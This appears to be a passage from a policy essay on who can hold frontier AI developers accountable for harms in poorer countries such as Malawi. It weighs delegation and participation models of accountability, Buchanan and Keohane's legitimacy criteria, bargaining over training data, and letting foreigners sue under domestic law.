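Most countries would have no part in Belfield's partnership, and most have little say in the existing arrangements. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's software in Malawi. Malawi has no frontier developer, did not sign the Paris Call and is not in the international network of testing institutes. Its citizens can't vote for the president who signed the Accord or for California's attorney general. Their government can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no power over the developer.

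The hospital's patients never gave the developer or its government any power, so under Grant and Keohane's delegation model they have no claim to hold anyone to account. The participation model gives them as strong a claim as patients in California who suffer the same harm.

Adding more rich democracies to a forum would not solve this. Buchanan and Keohane point out that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners. An institution that answers only to democracies, which are usually richer, may therefore serve the world's poorest people badly. If American and European officials agreed to accept a risk in return for faster growth, their voters could get much of the growth while people everywhere shared the risk.

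Buchanan and Keohane want an institution to respect basic human rights, justify its important decisions publicly and make its information available worldwide, so that independent groups can speak up for people whom governments ignore. They don't think everyone affected must take part in its decisions, at least for now. This is practical, but it would be of limited help to Malawi, where a local group might lack the staff to interpret a technical report. Buchanan and Keohane also leave penalties mainly to national legislatures, and the legislatures with the most power over American developers are the US Congress and the California legislature.

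Poorer countries could try to bargain for more. Rich countries have an interest in preventing the misuse of AI in poorer ones, since the harm could spread. In a footnote, Belfield also compares poorer countries' position to that of countries seeking a share of the benefits from their genetic resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Training data might be a similar resource. But Indonesia gained its bargaining power over flu vaccines by withholding virus samples, and a country can't withhold public text that developers have already copied.

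A legislature could give foreigners some power without waiting for a global agreement. It could let people harmed abroad complain to its AI regulator and sue developers on the same terms as residents. The hospital in Malawi would then have a forum that could question the developer and impose consequences, though it would still have no say in how much risk the developer could take.
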